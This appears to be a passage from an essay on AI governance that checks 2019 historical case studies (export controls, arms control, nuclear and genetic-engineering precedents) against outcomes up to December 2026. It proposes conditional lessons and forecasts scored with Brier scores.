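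We can test this explanation by supposing that the Democrats had won in 2024. The American safety institute might have had more money and a steadier mission, and more countries might have signed the A Coruña text. Companies would still have led AI development, and Russia could still have blocked a treaty in Geneva. Chip controls would probably have continued too, since they began under Biden and survived under Trump.

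Policy also changed a good deal without an election. The same administration loosened the chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The director of the American AI standards centre resigned in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Elections explain much of the American record on diplomacy and safety bodies, but not the overall direction of the results in the table.

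### What history told a reader in 2019

The historical lessons added least where they were most clearly right, because those outcomes were easy to predict without them. Anyone who simply expected present arrangements to continue would have predicted that companies would stay in the lead, armed forces would buy more AI, treaty talks would stay stuck, and governments would sign general principles. Export controls were a little harder to predict, but the Commerce Department had already opened its review.

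History was more useful in the forecasts that partly held. A reader of Leung's thesis in 2019 would have doubted that staff protests could keep AI companies out of defence work, expected Washington to constrain those companies more, and not relied on export controls to stop the technology spreading. Commentators at the time, by contrast, were calling the companies too big to regulate and their researchers newly powerful. But the thesis's reader would also have looked for military AI mostly among little-known contractors and might have paid too little attention to chips.

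Leung's method also relies on continuity. She assumed that AI would follow the path of earlier technologies, whereas the simple expectation is that AI's own politics will stay as they are. Her method helps most when recent events are unusual, as they were just after the Maven protest, and less when AI really does differ from earlier technologies.

She took that possibility seriously. Predictions from common patterns leave no room for exceptional events, Leung wrote, and such events often shape history.

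By 2026 there were some signs of each exception she had allowed for. AI companies had become extremely rich, rivalry with China had led to the chip controls, though not to a national AI project, and researchers had founded a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. None of this has proved her forecasts wrong, but it may help explain why five of the six held only in part.

Leung also acknowledged that her model makes the pattern look inevitable, and asked whether people could intervene at particular moments to avoid damaging conflicts. Some of the people who studied these precedents later had a chance to intervene in this way.

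### Forecasters in government

Jason Matheny, who had requested Allen and Chan's report, later held several influential posts. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He also founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which lists three White House titles he then received, all in technology and national security. He led White House policy in that field before becoming head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), published by Congress.

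Greg Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI institute.

Matheny's case is the most suggestive because of its timing. The first chip controls came out three months after he moved to RAND, so officials were probably working on them while he was at the White House. In 2021 the commission he sat on had also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines. But a job title shows only that someone had access to a decision, not that they changed it or that a precedent persuaded anyone. The commission's argument relied on China's need for foreign chipmaking machines, and an official could accept that argument without knowing about the Nene engine.

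Allen predicted that armed forces would adopt AI and then worked for a Pentagon centre that helped them do it. The Pentagon had already set up the centre and started Project Maven before he arrived, so the trend did not depend on him. Leung's British post gave her no authority over American export controls, so it can't explain why her forecast about them came true. She might have had some influence through an article on export controls for AI that she published with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe in 2019.

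Authors can influence policy without holding office. Ding's book has attracted interest from Microsoft and from Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, according to Good Authority. If officials adopt a forecast as a plan and it comes true, its success is weaker evidence that history can predict anything. Influence can also make a forecast look worse than it was, as could happen if an official took Leung's doubts about export controls seriously and designed better controls.

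## How should case studies of past technologies be done differently?

A case study should state when its lesson applies, what the author expects to happen, and by what date. Few of the early studies did all three, but one short article from 2019 explained well when its lesson applied, though the US government ignored its main advice.

In *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), Leung, Fischer and Dafoe urged Washington not to rely on export controls. They argued that controls work best when the countries imposing them make so much of the product that buyers can't easily go elsewhere, and when officials can track it, which is easier with large objects that leave through a few ports. They thought most of what goes into AI met neither condition, but they named a "notable exception", the equipment and expertise for making AI chips, in which a few democracies still had an edge.

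Three years later the United States restricted exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. This would have surprised readers who remembered only the headline advice, that export controls are a poor tool for new dual-use technologies, and not the two conditions, which would have told them where to expect controls.

### Give the conditions, and say when to drop the lesson

Allen and Chan's claim that AI development has few physical signs failed because they stated it without a condition. They could have written that it would hold as long as developers could train a leading system in an ordinary server room, and that readers should drop it once companies began building data centres that need as much power as a town.

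An author should choose cases by the same conditions. For example, an author who chose cases by who pays for the technology would have given aerospace little weight.

Case studies also need to include failures of control. AI researchers borrowed the name and some of the spirit of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, but that field later had a much less encouraging episode. Vermeer recounts that in 2015 scientists called for a pause in making heritable genetic changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and was later sentenced to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it.

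Vermeer's explanation is that by then more people had a stake in the research, more money was involved, and the argument was about ethics as well as laboratory safety. AI in 2019 looked more like gene editing in 2018 than like genetic engineering in 1975. Comparing the two genetics episodes would have given an author good reason to doubt that the Asilomar AI Principles would restrain anyone.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* takes this broader approach to weapons. It examines why some arms control measures succeed and others fail, and includes a long appendix of historical attempts.

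Cases where nobody tried to control a technology are useful too, because they show what might have happened without controls. If few countries acquire an expensive weapon after a treaty, the reason may be the cost and not the treaty. The internet comes close to being a technology that nobody tried to control. The US government paid for much of its early development, but handed its main network to private companies in 1995 and deliberately avoided direct control of the software.

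### Check what happened in the precedent

Allen and Chan could have avoided their mistake about the ban on aerial bombing by reading the treaty texts.

Leung and colleagues made a similar mistake with satellites. They wrote that a law tightening export controls on satellites helped reduce the American share of the world market for satellite components from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. But the law took effect only in March 1999, so it can't explain most of that fall. Export controls may still have hurt the industry, but these figures are poor evidence that they did.

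Even small errors can matter to a forecaster. Vermeer dates the American guidelines on genetic engineering to 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference, but the National Institutes of Health issued them in June 1976. A forecaster using the episode to estimate how quickly a government can turn scientists' advice into rules would therefore get about 16 months, counting from the conference.

### Vermeer's conditions, applied to AI in December 2026

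Vermeer's RAND report is the closest existing model for conditional lessons. He doesn't pick one precedent for AI. He describes three situations and says which precedent would suit each:

- If AI poses serious risks, needs large resources and depends on physical things that officials can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may be useful.
- If AI poses little risk, governments can mostly leave it to private bodies that agree on technical standards, as they did with the internet.
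- If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls and look to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

He also rates the four older technologies on the features he considers most relevant. The last two columns of the table apply the same features to AI in December 2026.

| Feature | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Training frontier AI | Open-weight models after release |
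|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Physical assets that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly chips | No |

Training frontier AI matches nuclear technology on all four features, so Vermeer's conditions now favour the nuclear model for the most capable systems. The match is recent, because in 2019 a university laboratory could still train a respectable language model.

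A released open-weight model matches encryption on all four, but Vermeer treats the history of encryption as a warning. He recommends the genetic engineering approach for such cases because the encryption controls went badly, even though genetic engineering matches on only two. The closest precedent therefore helps predict what will probably happen, but it may be the opposite of what a government should copy.

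The two AI columns also describe the same capabilities at different times. If open-weight models are three months behind the best closed ones, a government using nuclear-style controls has about three months before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. For hacking capabilities, it has six or seven months.

Vermeer's political conditions are harder to meet. He thinks something like an IAEA for AI might help if all parties agree that certain risks need to be reduced, but they don't agree on that. For the genetic engineering approach, he names the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a body that companies and academics trust. Its AI centre is now short of money and has stopped publishing its test results, so the institute is less able to broker shared rules than he expected.

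His report gives a good rule for when to drop the nuclear model. Controlling specialised hardware may no longer work if people can easily build dangerous AI models on general-purpose computers, which hasn't happened yet. But the report sets no threshold for "substantial resources" and gives no dates or probabilities, so two readers could apply its conditions honestly and choose different governance models.

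### Keep forecasts apart from advice

The Belfer Center summary of Allen and Chan's lesson on arms races contains, within two sentences, a forecast that preventing wider military use of AI is "likely impossible" and an instruction to pursue safe management instead. A critic who rejects one may feel obliged to dispute the other.

Leung separated forecast from advice almost by accident. In her thesis she predicted that the government would use export controls, and in an article a month later she advised against relying on them. The government ignored her advice and used them, so her forecast came true.

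Whether the advice was good depends partly on another forecast, that controls would be costly for American companies. Authors should record such forecasts separately from their advice, because people can check them even when nobody follows the advice. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) offers some early evidence. It reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule on rented computing. Delayed business may come back, so the final cost could be much lower.

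### Two lessons rewritten from 2019

Suppose an author had sat down on 1 December 2019 to rewrite two of the early lessons as seven-year forecasts.

The lesson "Arms races can be managed" is hard to rewrite because people use "arms race" so loosely. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), both critics and supporters of military AI had made it a catchphrase. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", while others thought it was well under way. Someone writing a case study would do better to avoid the term and ask what rivals will agree to.

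*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives conditions that the author could have drawn from older history. The new wording might be: "Major powers will accept a binding limit on an AI weapon only if each thinks the weapon is more dangerous than useful and can check that the others comply. This lesson should be dropped if two of them give up a weapon they already rely on without any way to check each other's compliance."

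The export control lesson might become: "American controls will restrict AI where the United States and its allies make nearly all of a product and officials can track it. Today that means advanced chips and the machines that make them. This lesson no longer applies if other countries can make comparable chips in the quantities they need." The lesson still holds by that last test in December 2026, because Huawei can't meet demand.

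Each lesson then needs forecasts that someone else can score. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the author gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast for 1 December 2026 | Illustrative probability | How to decide | Outcome | Brier score |
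|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty in force binds at least two of the United States, China and Russia to limit an AI weapon | 5% | Treaty text and list of parties | No | 0.0025 |
| If such a treaty is in force by December 2023, no party has accused another of breaking it | 60% | Official statements by the parties | Void | None |
| The American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons | 20% | Both governments' published accounts | Yes, November 2024 | 0.64 |
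| The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China for at least a year | 75% | Published Commerce Department rules | Yes, since October 2022 | 0.0625 |
| The best publicly available Chinese model is at least 12 months behind the best American one | 30% | Majority of three experts named in 2019 | No, about three months | 0.09 |

The probabilities are only illustrations. Anyone inventing them in 2026 already knows the outcomes, so the scores show how the marking works, not how well an author writing in 2019 would have done.

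The four scores average about 0.20, only a little better than forecasting 50% each time. The average is that poor mainly because of the forecast about nuclear weapons, and would be about 0.05 without it. One miss doesn't make that a bad forecast, so authors should publish many forecasts.

The treaty forecast scored extremely well but deserves little credit, because almost anyone would have given a low probability. The forecast on chip controls scored 0.0625. That is better, though not hugely so, than the 0.16 a reader who knew only about the Commerce Department's 2018 review might have scored by saying 60%.

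The void forecast comes closest to Allen and Chan's claim that arms races can be managed. Nobody can score it because there was no treaty to test, and reporting that is more informative than calling the lesson right or wrong.

The wording of the chip forecast matters a lot. A forecast that "the United States will restrict exports of AI" would have come true in just over five weeks, because in January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for a narrow type of software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. This was not the kind of restriction people had feared or hoped for in 2019.

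Dates need the same care. On 16 November, Johnson (2026) reported the rule on rented computing in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, but AIAIAI.FYI dates it to 19 November, the day from which the rule's 90-day deadline is counted. A forecast with a deadline of 17 November would need to specify whether an announcement is enough.

The author should choose the scoring date in advance and have someone else score all the forecasts, including the dull and void ones. Tetlock and colleagues could score expert forecasts after 25 years because the experts had given probabilities at the start. Waiting that long to check the conditions would be a mistake with AI. Hatz suggests the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than researchers can publish, so it seems sensible to check the conditions every year or two and leave the original forecasts unchanged.

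### Does precision lose what is valuable in history?

A historian might object that this reduces a rich account to a few forecasting questions. Readers can learn from the Baruch Plan how mistrust can ruin a reasonable proposal, and a percentage can't convey that. Hatz's other uses of analogy, such as supplying concepts, don't need forecasts either.

But a forecast takes up only a paragraph, so the author can keep the rest of the case study. The more serious problem is that the questions that can be scored clearly are often not the ones people care about. The forecast about Chinese models, for example, has a clear answer, but that answer doesn't show whether chip controls worked. Making several forecasts about the same lesson, on chip supply and prices as well as models, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

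### Can three or four cases support a probability?

A few case studies can't support a precise estimate of how often a trend occurs. Four of Leung's trends appeared in all three of her histories. Even if those histories were a random sample, which they weren't, the true frequency of such a trend could be as low as 29% at the usual 95% confidence level. A single case, such as the Baruch Plan, is far too little evidence for estimating a frequency.

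A probability in a case study is better read as the author's degree of belief, based on the cases and everything else the author knows. Authors already express such beliefs when they write "likely" or "probably". A number makes the belief clear enough to criticise, and leaving it out doesn't make the evidence any stronger. An author who is very unsure can give a range, such as 50% to 80%, and name one figure within it for scoring.

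### What if the forecast changes what people do?

President Kennedy's fear of up to 25 nuclear-armed countries did not come true. Vermeer lists several steps governments took afterwards: a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and a group to restrain nuclear exports in 1974. If fears like Kennedy's helped bring these about, it would be a mistake to count his forecast as a failure, because it was a useful warning.

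Kennedy could have made the forecast conditional on governments taking no new steps. It would then no longer have applied after the 1968 treaty. Because governments are always doing something, such a condition could excuse any failed warning, so the forecaster must say in advance which steps would count.

Some forecasts could also help bring about what they predict, for example by persuading officials that export controls are inevitable. An author worried about this can leave a sealed copy with a journal and publish the forecast after its deadline. Officials would then get no warning from it, so sealing a forecast is better for testing a method than for advising a government.
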